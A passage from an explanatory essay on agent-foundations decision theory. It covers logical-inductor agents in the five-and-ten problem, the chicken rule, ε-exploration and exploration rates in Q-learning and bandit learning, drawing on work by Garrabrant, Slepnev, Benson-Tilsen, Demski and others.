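| Wealthy trader sells contracts on the $10 at 1 cent | $99 | $99 (refund) | $0 |
| Better-informed trader buys contracts on the $10 at 1 cent | $1 | $1 (refund) | $100 (payout) |

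The wealthy trader would lose badly on its sales if the agent ever took the $10, but they cost it nothing as long as the agent takes the $5.

In a comment under the post, Sam Eisenstat points out that a trader can build conditional contracts out of ordinary bets. Suppose a share in "Aₙ = 10" costs $0.001 and a share in "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" costs $0.00001, so the conditional probability of Uₙ = 1 is 0.01. A trader sells one share in "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" and uses the proceeds to buy a hundredth of a share in "Aₙ = 10". If the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false and the trader owes nothing. If the agent takes the $10, the trader owes $1 and receives 1 cent, so it loses 99 cents per contract, as in the table.

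### The wealthy trader

Garrabrant's inductor resembles the one in *Logical Induction*, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. Each day goes as follows:

1. The wealthy trader bets on contracts for both bills until E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] is about 0.5 and E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10] is about 0. The other traders do not have enough money to move these prices much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
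3. The contracts on the $5 pay what they cost, because their price was accurate. The contracts on the $10 are void.
4. The wealthy trader has all its money back and does the same thing the next day.

This schedule assumes that, before the next day's trading, the deductive process determines what the agent did and what it received. If the process is slower, the trader can wait to recover its stakes and repeat the strategy on more widely spaced days.

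A trader that values the $10 correctly can buy the underpriced contracts, but it only ever receives refunds, so it never gains the wealth it would need to raise the price. This persistent underpricing doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, which rules out only prices that let some trader make unlimited profits.

The unequal wealth is easy to arrange. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the k-th trader on the list has a starting weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. The list must include every efficient trader, but it may repeat some of them many times. A trader that fills the first ten places has 99.9% of the starting weight. The algorithm also chooses prices so that the traders' combined gains can never exceed $1. The others could therefore become much richer only by taking money from the wealthy trader, which is not losing any.

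### Why better reasoning does not correct the price

An inductor can give the right payoff rule a probability near 1 and still give the $10 a value near zero. In the example above, "Aₙ = 10" has probability 0.001 and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" has probability 0.00001. If the prices are consistent, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" has the remaining 0.00099. The sentence "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" is false only in that last case, so its probability is 0.99901. But the agent uses the conditional probability of Uₙ = 1 given Aₙ = 10, which is 0.00001/0.001, or 0.01.

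The discrepancy can last because the agent never takes the $10. A logical inductor's probability for "Aₙ = 10" then correctly tends to 0, and its probability for the payoff rule correctly tends to 1. But the ratio of two probabilities that both tend to 0 can stay at 0.01, even as the error in each probability also tends to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, for a theory with that sentence added as an axiom. This doesn't help if the agent takes the $5, because "Aₙ = 10" then contradicts the original theory. Once the contradiction is found, no consistent assignment of truth values remains in which a trader could profit, so any prices satisfy the criterion. The material conditional "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true of a proof-based agent for much the same reason.

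The wealthy trader must keep the price of "Aₙ = 10" slightly above zero. The paper defines a conditional probability as 1 when its condition has probability zero, so a price of zero would give the $10 an expected utility of 1 and make the agent take it. To keep the price up, the trader has to buy some worthless shares, but its total spending on them stays finite if it lets the price shrink quickly enough from day to day.

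### How this differs from a stuck bandit player

The greedy bandit player and the logical-inductor agent both get no feedback about the action they avoid. But the bandit player's low estimate is an average of real rewards from unlucky early tries, and it stays fixed because no new rewards come in.

The logical-inductor agent can undervalue the $10 without any bad luck, and it may never have taken the $10. Its estimate can still change, since the market sets a new price every day for a new pair of sentences about Aₙ and Uₙ, and any trader can push the price up by buying. The false value persists because the bets against it never settle. Extra thinking time would let an ordinary forecaster correct a bad estimate, but here it leaves the better-informed traders with no winnings to collect.

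A single successful pull can correct the bandit player's false belief, but a single day of taking the $10 just transfers some money from the wealthy trader to its opponents. The price recovers only after enough money has changed hands.

### Is the wealthy trader a fair test?

Garrabrant proves that a bad logical inductor exists, but doesn't show how common such inductors are. A reader asked whether the wealthy trader was representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often use something like worst-case analysis with a hostile, wealthy trader. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but calls this a difficult question.

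Eisenstat also describes an inductor that handles this particular example correctly. Its prices obey the rules of propositional logic exactly, and it gives probability 1 to everything already proved. Since Uₙ = Aₙ/10 by definition, "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" has a short proof. The probability of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is not 1" is therefore exactly zero, so the wealthy trader cannot distort the ratio. If "Aₙ = 10" has positive probability, then E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10] is 1, and the agent takes the $10.

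This works because the agent can prove what each action pays. The construction stands in for harder problems in which no such proof is available in time and the agent must generalise from experience. In those problems, the wealthy trader can again sell contracts on the untaken action at any price. Eisenstat says this kind of problem will require new ideas.

One can also deny that the agent is making a mistake. The order of the traders is arbitrary, and it determines which hypotheses have the most influence early on. If we treat that order as part of the agent's character, then an agent that always takes the $5 has a strong built-in preference for the $5. In that case, a utility function that ranks the $10 higher misdescribes what the agent wants, and a designer who wants an agent that takes the $10 should order the traders differently.

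This reading is right that the behaviour depends on the order, and it may help describe an agent from the outside. It is less useful to a designer who has already written Uₙ into the agent's code and has no obvious way to tell a good order from a bad one. The price is also still wrong. A contract that would pay $1 sells for 1 cent, and the error goes undetected only because the contract is never settled.

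### Making the contracts settle

A reader of the post proposed funding extra traders to keep the market's probability for each action at or above ε, without making the agent take each action that often. Eisenstat answered that this would not work, because the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. Whenever the agent takes the $5, the trader's contracts are void, however likely the $10 seemed beforehand.

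ε-exploration ensures that it does. Garrabrant's modified agent checks the market's predictions about its own action before it compares the two bills:

```
take the $5    if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε
take the $10   if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε
take the $5    if E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > E[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10]
take the $10   otherwise
```

The agent can explore without a random number generator. Suppose the wealthy trader is still holding down the value of the $10, so the agent takes the $10 only when it explores, which it does whenever the market gives that action a probability below ε. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" were predictably below ε, traders would profit by buying shares, because the agent would take the $10. If it were predictably above ε, they would profit by selling, because the agent would take the $5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such self-defeating sentences converges to the threshold. It ends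 up so close to ε that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, so the agent's exploration is in effect random to everyone in the market.

With ε = 0.01, the agent takes the $10 on roughly one day in 100. If the wealthy trader sells 100 contracts on the $10 every day at 1 cent each, then in every 100 days it gets its stake back on about 99 and loses $99 on the other. It has no winning days to offset the loss, and it cannot sit out the exploratory days because it cannot predict them. The traders on the other side gain $99 each time. If the price stayed low, their profits would grow without limit while they risked very little, which the logical induction criterion forbids. The price must therefore rise towards the true value of $1. The agent then prefers the $10 and takes the $5 only when it explores.

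Garrabrant states the resulting guarantee as a bound on the lower density of taking the $5:

lim inf (number of days up to N on which the agent takes the $5) / N ≤ ε, as N → ∞

For any margin, however small, there are infinitely many days on which the agent's share of $5 choices so far is at most ε plus that margin. The share does not have to stay that low between those days.

A logical inductor can keep undervaluing the ten dollars because its calibration guarantee is conditional. If it keeps giving some type of sentence a probability near 1%, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, that proportion converges to about 1%. But the proportion may never converge. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π makes each block entirely true or entirely false. A probability of 50% is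 reasonable for every sentence, but the newest complete block always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so the proportion that are true keeps swinging up and down instead of converging.

Exploration could bunch together in the same way, and the agent might take the $5 for an enormous number of days in a row. The paper proves a stronger result for days spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out each outcome before the next prediction is due. On those days the average error converges to zero, but they may be only a tiny fraction of all days.

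Even when exploration is evenly spread, it keeps lowering the agent's average utility. Taking the $5 on 1% of days reduces the average from 1 to 0.995, and this loss does not shrink over time because the argument as given needs a fixed ε. Garrabrant is more worried about agents that make many decisions, for which taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous, and about Newcomb-like problems, where exploratory and deliberate actions can have different consequences. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) agree that randomising over actions can repair an agent that maximises expected utility under a logical inductor. But they object to making randomisation a requirement of rationality, partly because an agent that randomises to minimise its regret can end up with less reward than it otherwise could.

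## What is the chicken rule, and how is it like random exploration?

Under the chicken rule, a proof-based agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action at once. The exploring agent built on a logical inductor, which came several years later, has a similar safeguard. It takes a bill whenever the market gives a probability near zero that it will. In a comment under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Nesov dates the chicken rule to April 2011 and gives an early wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." The usual name compares the agent to a driver in the game of chicken, who wins by committing not to swerve.

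### An agent that consults an oracle

Slepnev's agent can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops only if it finds one, so the agent can also use the oracle to find out whether the sentence has a proof. The agent therefore needs no time limit. Slepnev disliked the time limits in earlier designs because nothing in the decision problem determines what they should be.

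Let S be a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic. The agent has the source code of both itself and the world, and works as follows:

```
Agent:
    1. if S proves "A ≠ a" for some action a, take a
    2. for each action a, find a utility u such that
       S proves "A = a → U = u"
       (if some action has no such u, give up)
    3. take the action with the highest u
```

Slepnev tests it on Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Action 1 is taking only the closed box, and action 2 is taking both.

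```
World:
    closed box = 1,000,000 if A = 1, otherwise 0
    U = closed box             if A = 1
    U = closed box + 1,000     if A = 2
```

The world runs the agent's program once to fill the closed box and again to work out the payoff, so the prediction always matches the choice. Two lemmas show that the agent takes only the closed box.

- **Lemma 1.** S proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000". Both follow from the world's code, whatever the agent's code contains.
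- **Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "A = 1 → U = 42". By Lemma 1, action 1 would then pay two different amounts, so S would also prove "A ≠ 1". Step 1 would make the agent take action 1, and S would have proved something false.

Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If S is sound, the agent finds exactly the two correct payoffs in step 2 and takes the $1,000,000. The same argument works for the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program.

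### A threat the agent never carries out

If S is sound, the agent never acts on step 1. If S proved "A ≠ a", the agent would take a and make that sentence false, but a sound theory proves no false sentences. The step still matters because removing it would change what S can prove.

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem is a proof of the sentence P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Without the chicken rule, a proof of P makes the agent take the $5, which makes P true, so P is provable by Löb's theorem. S can also prove from the world's code that taking the $10 pays $10, so a proof of P would yield a proof that the agent does not take the $10. An agent that follows the chicken rule and checks the $10 first would then take it at once, making P false, so a sound theory cannot prove P about this agent.

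The rule works by preventing S, the theory the agent reasons with, from proving which action the agent will take. Anyone who accepts that S is sound can work out that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. S cannot prove this, because it would then also prove "A ≠ 2" and trigger the rule. Nor can S prove Lemma 2, which depends on the soundness of S. But S can still prove what would follow from each action, which is all the agent needs. Nesov observes in the comments that the rule forces S to provide a consistent theory of the consequences of every possible action. For example, "A = 2" can be added to S as an axiom without contradiction, and in the extended theory the agent gets $1,000.

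### Doing without the oracle

No real program has a halting oracle. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, gives a version of the chicken rule for agents with limited computing time. It is based on the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The proof supposes there is a universal predictor, then constructs a program that computes the predictor's verdict on that program and does the opposite. An agent can do the same with its own inference system.

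Suppose the honest proofs of the payoffs have length at most L, and the agent examines proofs in order of length. A spurious proof of length L or less about some action would give a different payoff from the honest proof about that action. Together, the two would prove that the agent does not take the action, and the combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L. The agent therefore starts by searching all proofs up to that length, and if it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action. If the theory is sound, the search finds no such proof, so every spurious proof is longer than L. The agent then reaches the honest proofs first and acts on them.

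The designer has to know L in advance. A reader objected that the length of the initial search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might make the honest proofs longer and raise L. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this could happen, and that the method needs a value of L that still holds after the increase. Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because its honest proofs use only the world's code.

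### Is there another way to win?

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an oracle agent that has no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first u for which "A = a → U = u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The agent knows its search order, which is dangerous.

For every action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first utility on its list. If any false payoff is provable for an action, then so is the statement that the agent does not take that action. Every claim about the action's payoff is then vacuously true and provable, so the agent accepts the first one it tries.

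Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If the theory proved "A ≠ 10", the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and would take the $5. A proof of "A ≠ 10" would therefore make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the agent gets $5. Leaving ties aside, an agent with two options takes the worse one exactly when the first utility it tries for the better option is lower than both the worse option's true payoff and the first utility it tries for the worse option.

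The remedy is to try the highest possible utility first for every action, or a symbol for infinity if there is no highest. A proof of "A ≠ 10" would then make the agent record the top value for the $10 and take it, which would make "A ≠ 10" false, so a sound theory has no such proof. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. It also resembles the optimistic starting values of a bandit learner, except that the agent never has to take the action and get less than it expected.

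Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best available payoff. If the list for some action starts lower, there are payoffs for which that action is the best and the agent never takes it. The theorem assumes:

- a deterministic world whose code the agent knows
- a payoff that depends only on which action the agent takes
- a proof in Peano arithmetic of what the chosen action pays
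- an agent that reasons only by proof, with a halting oracle.

The result compares search orders within one design, so a quite different design might still avoid the rule. A more general theorem narrows this gap by covering any agent that learns about the world only by asking which utilities provably follow from which actions, and that reaches a decision whatever possible answers it gets. If such an agent does as well as possible in every world that simply maps actions to payoffs, it must play chicken against each action in turn and then take the one with the highest provable payoff. If it did not play chicken against one of the actions, there would be a simple world where it provably avoids that action. The proof does not depend on the action's payoff there, so the agent would also avoid the action in a world where it had a very high payoff.

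In a world where the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could get around both theorems by asking what payoff some other program would get in its place, which has a straightforward answer. Benson-Tilsen does not take this route because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, which requires reasoning about their own output. The theorems also have little bearing on games between such agents, because an agent often cannot prove what a player with its own oracle will do.

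Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and asks whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

### Playing chicken implicitly

Later proof-based agents often have no explicit chicken step. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, under the username cousin_it, 2017) describes one such agent in provability logic, which treats "is provable" as an operator. Agents written this way are called modal agents. This one finds every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows" and takes the action paired with the best outcome among these sentences.

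In a comment, Demski explains why this contains a sort of chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The action would go to the top of the list. The 2011 agent needs a separate rule because it looks for only one utility per action and might stop after finding a low one. An agent that compares all provable utilities would also find the high one.

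The implicit rule is slightly weaker than the explicit one. Fallenstein points out in the same comments that an agent with the implicit rule can still prove spurious conditionals, but only if it gets the best possible outcome anyway. Suppose the only possible outcomes are $5 and $10, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10 bill. It can prove that taking the $10 bill pays $10. Since no outcome is better and ties go to the $10 bill, it can also prove that it will take that bill. It can then prove the spurious sentence "if I take the $5, I get $10", which does no harm because the tie still goes to the $10 bill. An agent with the explicit rule could never prove which bill it takes.

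The two versions seem equally good in practice. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* concerns a modal agent that looks for proofs of the best outcome first, then the second best, and so on. On any decision problem where the outcome provably depends only on the action, this agent does at least as well as any rival modal agent, provided its theory is strong enough to prove what the rival does and gets. A comment under the post reports that Fallenstein checked the argument for agents with an explicit chicken step and found that it should work for them too.

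### From the chicken rule to random exploration

An agent that uses probabilities has a different reason for not wanting to be certain of its choice. If P(A = a) is zero, the conditional expected utility of a is undefined. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski shows that the chicken rule and ε-exploration are the two ends of a chain of four rules:

| Rule | The agent takes action a when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
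| Chicken rule | it proves that it will not take a | No proof rules out a |
| Zero-probability rule | P(A = a) = 0 | The expected utility of a is always defined |
| Threshold rule | P(A = a) < ε | The agent gets experience of a |
| Random exploration | a random draw, with probability ε, tells it to | The agent gets experience of a |

The chicken rule can also be written so that the agent takes any action it gives probability zero, instead of any action it can prove it won't take. If the agent gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can disprove, the two versions apply in the same cases, and neither is ever triggered if the agent's theory is sound. With other kinds of probability, the rule may give very little protection. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework, due to Paul Christiano and others, it may secure only an infinitesimal probability for an action, one smaller than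 every positive real number.

Raising the threshold from zero to ε is a larger change. It is made because conditional expectations are unreliable for very improbable actions as well as undefined for impossible ones, since the agent has little experience of either. The threshold rule therefore treats "almost certainly not" the same as "certainly not". Unlike the previous two rules, this one is triggered in practice, so the agent takes actions that it rates as worse and does worse as a result.

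Like the chicken rule, random exploration occasionally makes the agent take an action it doesn't favour. But it doesn't use the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, so it also works for agents that have no such forecast, including every bandit learner with a table of averages. Exact copies of an agent explore at different times if their random draws are independent, whereas a rule that depends only on the agent's own beliefs triggers at the same moment in every copy. When a reader of Slepnev's post suggested replacing the chicken rule with a tiny probability of random action, Slepnev replied that the copies would need correlated randomness for this to work as intended, which is unrealistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the run of the program that fills the box might explore when the run that makes the choice does not.

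### A coin made from forecasts

Garrabrant's exploring agent follows the threshold rule, using its own forecasts instead of a random number generator. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this way of implementing ε-exploration.

Garrabrant's self-prediction algorithms show the mechanism in isolation. Each day n, a program asks a logical inductor for the probability of its own output and acts against the answer:

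```
go left    if Pₙ(Aₙ = left) < p
go right   otherwise
```

With p = ½, the program goes left whenever left seems less likely than right. As with the exploring agent, the inductor's probability settles at the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend whose brain scanner can read your beliefs exactly. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim is false if you then give it 80% or more and true otherwise, so your estimate is pushed so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

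The chicken rule contradicts predictions about the agent's action, but the effect differs between a theory of arithmetic and a logical inductor. The theory can leave the action undecided, so the rule never fires. The inductor has to assign a probability to every sentence, and the only stable probability is at the rule's threshold, where the agent sometimes takes the action and sometimes doesn't.

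A designer can imitate a coin with any bias by choosing p. The exploring agent in effect uses two such coins, one for each bill, both with a small p.

Self-defeating sentences imitate coin tosses imperfectly. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true ones converges to p on every infinite subsequence that an efficient method can pick out, even a method that uses the market's prices. Real coin tosses meet this definition with probability 1. The theorems do not guarantee that self-defeating sentences meet it, so an agent's exploration may bunch together.

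### Models and data

The chicken rule and exploration protect against different kinds of ignorance. *Troll Bridge* explains the difference using models, which are the possible worlds that fit everything the agent believes. The chicken rule ensures that for each action there is a model in which the agent takes it, so the agent can reason sensibly about what would follow. Exploration ensures that the agent's experience includes each action, so the agent can estimate the consequences from data.

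Slepnev's agent in Newcomb's problem needs only the models. It never takes both boxes, so it has no record of the result, but it can read the $1,000 payoff from the world's code. On a slot machine with unknown odds, the agent would give up at step 2, because no theorem of arithmetic states what an arm pays. A reader proposed scoring an action as 0 when the agent can prove nothing about its payoff. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a procedure but did not want to call the resulting agent optimal.

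A bandit learner needs only the data. It doesn't reason about its own code, so it can't reject an action because of a proof, and the chicken rule wouldn't help it.

The logical-inductor agent needs a positive probability of taking each action because it reasons about its own code, and it needs to actually try each one because bets on an untaken action never settle.

With either method, what the agent learns about an action it doesn't favour comes from unusual circumstances. With random exploration, the data come from rounds in which the exploration step chose the action. With the chicken rule, the circumstances are stranger, because they are models in which the agent's own logic has failed. Slepnev's agent has no reason to take both boxes, so in any model where it does, the chicken rule must have fired. In that model, S proves that the agent does not take both boxes, though S proves no such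 thing in reality. This doesn't affect what the boxes contain, but it matters a great deal in a world that treats an agent differently when its logic has failed.

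## How much exploration is enough?

An agent that explores at a fixed rate loses reward to exploration forever, but one that stops exploring may never correct a false estimate. Ideally, the agent would explore infinitely often, so that experience eventually corrects every mistake, but more and more rarely, so that the average loss shrinks to zero. Both are possible because the probability of exploring at each step can shrink towards zero while the sum of these probabilities is still infinite. How fast the probability can shrink depends on what the agent has to learn.

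### Rates that stop and rates that don't

Suppose the agent explores in round n with probability εₙ. The expected number of explorations over all time is ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … If this sum is finite, then with probability 1 the agent explores only finitely many times. If the sum is infinite and the decisions to explore are independent across rounds, then with probability 1 the agent explores infinitely often. Both results follow from the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which are standard in probability theory.

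| Probability of exploring in round n | Expected explorations in a million rounds | In a billion rounds | Does exploration ever stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1/n² | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 1/n | 14 | 21 | No |
| 1/√n | 2,000 | 63,000 | No |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | No |

If the agent explores in round n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that it explores at all after round 10 is below 0.001, so it is greedy almost from the start. If the probability is 1/n, the expected number of explorations grows without limit, roughly like the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, but the share of rounds spent exploring still falls to zero.

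At the rate 1/n, the gaps between explorations become very long. The chance that the agent does not explore in any of rounds N+1 through M is exactly N/M. After round one million, the agent therefore has an even chance of completing round two million without exploring again. It is certain to explore again, but the expected wait is infinite.

### What Q-learning needs

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the action values of a Q-learner converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The proof assumes a finite world in which rewards and next situations depend only on the current situation and action, and a table with a separate entry for each pair of the two. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every situation infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes α must also satisfy

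α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

where αₖ is the step size on the k-th try of that action in that situation. The choice αₖ = 1/k meets both conditions. Its infinite sum lets an estimate travel as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise in the rewards average out.

Watkins and Dayan call the infinite number of tries the most important condition, and remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. This condition concerns only the data. A Q-learner updates its estimates as though it will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it can therefore learn the optimal values while acting completely at random.

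Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, added a condition on behaviour. They call a policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if

1. it takes every action infinitely often in every situation that it visits infinitely often, and
2. in the limit, it takes the highest-rated action with probability 1.

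A Q-learner with a GLIE policy converges to the optimal values and to optimal behaviour. GLIE is still the standard condition for learners that use ε-exploration.

One way to satisfy it is to explore with probability c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to situation s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. It matters that each situation has its own counter. Suppose the learner instead uses a single clock, exploring with probability 1/t in round t, and can find some reward only by taking two exploratory actions in a row. The chance of exploring in both round t and round t + 1 is 1/(t(t + 1)), and these chances add up to 1 over all time, so the learner will probably find the reward early or not at all. With separate counters, it explores with probability c, c/2, c/3 and so on over successive visits to the situation that follows the first exploratory action, and that sum is infinite.

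A random choice on one visit changes the estimates that guide later ones, so the ordinary Borel–Cantelli lemma does not quite cover this case. Singh and colleagues use an extended version based on the probability of each exploration given everything that happened before it. They also assume that the learner can get from any situation to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

Exploration that never fades can change which action is best. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three situations, where going right from one of them is worth 75.8 and going left is worth 74.9. Going right leads to a situation where one action carries a penalty. If the learner takes exploratory actions half the time, it will sometimes take that action, and the values fall to 58.6 for right and 58.8 for left. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the action the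 learner actually takes next, so the estimates include the effect of exploratory actions. With a fixed amount of exploration of certain common kinds, SARSA converges to the best policy among those that explore in that way.

Singh and colleagues admit that this combination is a little self-contradictory. The proof requires step sizes that shrink to zero, so in the limit the learner still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds. If exploration fades instead, the learner adapts more and more slowly to changes in the world.

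### How often a good learner tries a worse arm

A learner can satisfy these conditions and still explore far too little to be useful. Bandit theory gives a more exact standard. Herbert Robbins proposed an early form of forced exploration for two arms. The player fixes in advance an endless list of rounds for pulling each arm, with the listed rounds becoming ever sparser. In all other rounds, the player pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. For example, if one arm's list is 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the other's is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, each arm gets about 1,000 forced pulls in a million rounds. The player's average reward converges to that of the best arm, but the method does not specify how sparse the lists should be.

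Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out the best possible rate. They consider any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem in a broad class. Over a long run of T rounds, such a learner must pull a worse arm j, on average, at least about

log T / KL(j, best)

times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how quickly samples from arm j reveal that they do not come from the best arm's distribution. For arms that either pay 1 or pay nothing, with success rates θ for the worse arm and λ for the best,

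KL = θ · log(θ/λ) + (1 − θ) · log((1 − θ)/(1 − λ))

The logarithm appears because a learner that wrongly drops the best arm loses reward proportional to T, so it has to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T. If an arm is as good as the best one, the chance that m pulls make it look like arm j shrinks roughly like e^(−m · KL). Setting this chance equal to 1/T gives m = log T / KL.

If two arms succeed 60% and 50% of the time, like the two agents in Choi and colleagues' delegation experiment, the divergence is about 0.0204. A good learner then pulls the worse arm about 49 · log T times, or roughly 680 times in a million rounds. If the worse arm succeeded 55% of the time, the learner would pull it about four times as often. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve this minimum in the long run, using upper confidence bounds much as UCB does.

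Exploring at the rate 1/n also produces a number of tries proportional to log T. But if the learner chooses between the two arms at random when it explores, and is stuck on the worse one, it makes only about seven forced tries of the better arm in a million rounds, which is far too few to tell 60% from 50%. The learner will eventually find out which arm is better, but that may take far longer than any period its designer cares about.

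Prior knowledge can remove the need for endless exploration. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied a player with two arms who knows the mean of the better arm and the gap Δ between the two means, but not which arm is better. A simple algorithm keeps this player's regret below Δ + 16/Δ however long the game lasts. For a gap of 0.1, that limit is about 160. Without such knowledge, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the game.

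### Why 1/n fails for a logical inductor

A bandit's arms stay the same, so an exploratory pull is about equally informative whenever it happens. But a logical-inductor agent faces a new decision every day, and a trader can treat some days differently from others.

Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n, and consider only the days that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). The exploration probabilities on those days add up to 2, but from day 1,024 onwards they add up to only about 0.002. The wealthy trader that holds down the value of the $10 can therefore do so on those days and trade honestly on all others. If it sells 100 contracts at 1 cent on each power of two, starting on day 1,024, it loses $99 whenever the agent explores, but its total expected loss is about 19 cents. The agent takes the $5 on nearly every power of two. This barely lowers its average over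 all days, but the most important decisions could fall on those days.

Slower rates have the same weakness. If the exploration probability tends to zero and a fast program can compute it, a trader can pick a day when it is below 1/2, a later day when it is below 1/4, a later day when it is below 1/8, and so on, so that the probabilities on those days have a finite sum.

An agent that uses its own market's forecasts to decide when to explore is even easier to exploit. On the chosen days, the trader can buy enough shares in "the agent takes the $10" to keep the price just above the threshold below which the agent explores. The agent then never explores on those days, and the trader spends only a finite total on these worthless shares.

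### Density-zero exploration

The agent needs an infinite amount of exploration on every infinite set of days that a trader could single out. Traders must be efficient, so it is enough to cover the sets for which a program can decide in polynomial time whether a given day belongs. There are infinitely many such sets, but they can all go on one list.

Garrabrant's solution, density-zero exploration, begins with a computable probability distribution p that gives every such set X a positive weight p(X), with weights that add up to 1. The agent can build it from a distribution over programs that provably run in polynomial time. For each set X and day n, define

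Xₙ = 1/k if day n is the k-th member of X, and Xₙ = 0 if day n is not in X

On day n the agent explores with probability

εₙ = Σ p(X) · Xₙ, summed over all the sets X

This gives enough exploration on every infinite set X. On the k-th member of X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k, because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative. Over all the members of X, the total is at least

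p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) = ∞

The overall rate of exploration, εₙ, also tends to zero. For any small positive number δ, a finite group of sets has all but δ/2 of the total weight. Since Xₙ is never more than 1, the remaining sets together contribute at most δ/2 on any day. For each set in the finite group, Xₙ tends to zero as n grows, so after some day the group's total contribution stays below δ/2. From then on, εₙ is less than δ. The long-run share of days on which the agent explores, called the density of those days, is therefore zero.

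For example, suppose p gives weight 1/2 to the set of all days and 1/4 to the powers of two, and ignore the sets that share the remaining quarter. Day 1,023 is the 1,023rd day and not a power of two, so the agent explores with probability about 0.05%. Day 1,024 is the 11th power of two, which adds (1/4) · (1/11) and raises the probability to about 2.3%. A trader that corrupts only the powers of two now encounters exploration repeatedly.

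The construction works for the same reason that separate counters work in GLIE exploration. A Q-learner counts its visits to each situation on a short list. The logical-inductor agent has no such list, so it counts the days it has seen of every kind that an efficient program could recognise.

### When the results come late

With real random draws, the Borel–Cantelli lemma ensures that the agent explores infinitely often on each set. For a deterministic agent that uses its market's forecasts in place of random draws, the same result follows from the logical induction criterion. Suppose the market gives exploration a probability of 1/k on the k-th day of some set, but the agent explores on only finitely many of those days. A trader could sell one share in "the agent explores today" on each of them. It would collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, which grows without limit, but pay out on only finitely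 many shares. The criterion rules this out, so the agent must explore infinitely often.

A gap in this argument was found in 2018. The trader has to know how its earlier bets turned out. A share that it sells for a few cents may cost it a dollar, so if results arrive very late and it keeps selling before then, its possible debts grow without limit and the criterion no longer applies. If the trader instead waits for each result before selling again, it may miss too many days. For example, if the result for day k arrives on day 2k, the trader sells on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and collects no more than $2 in total. Neither strategy makes unlimited money, so the proof fails, although exploration might still happen infinitely often.

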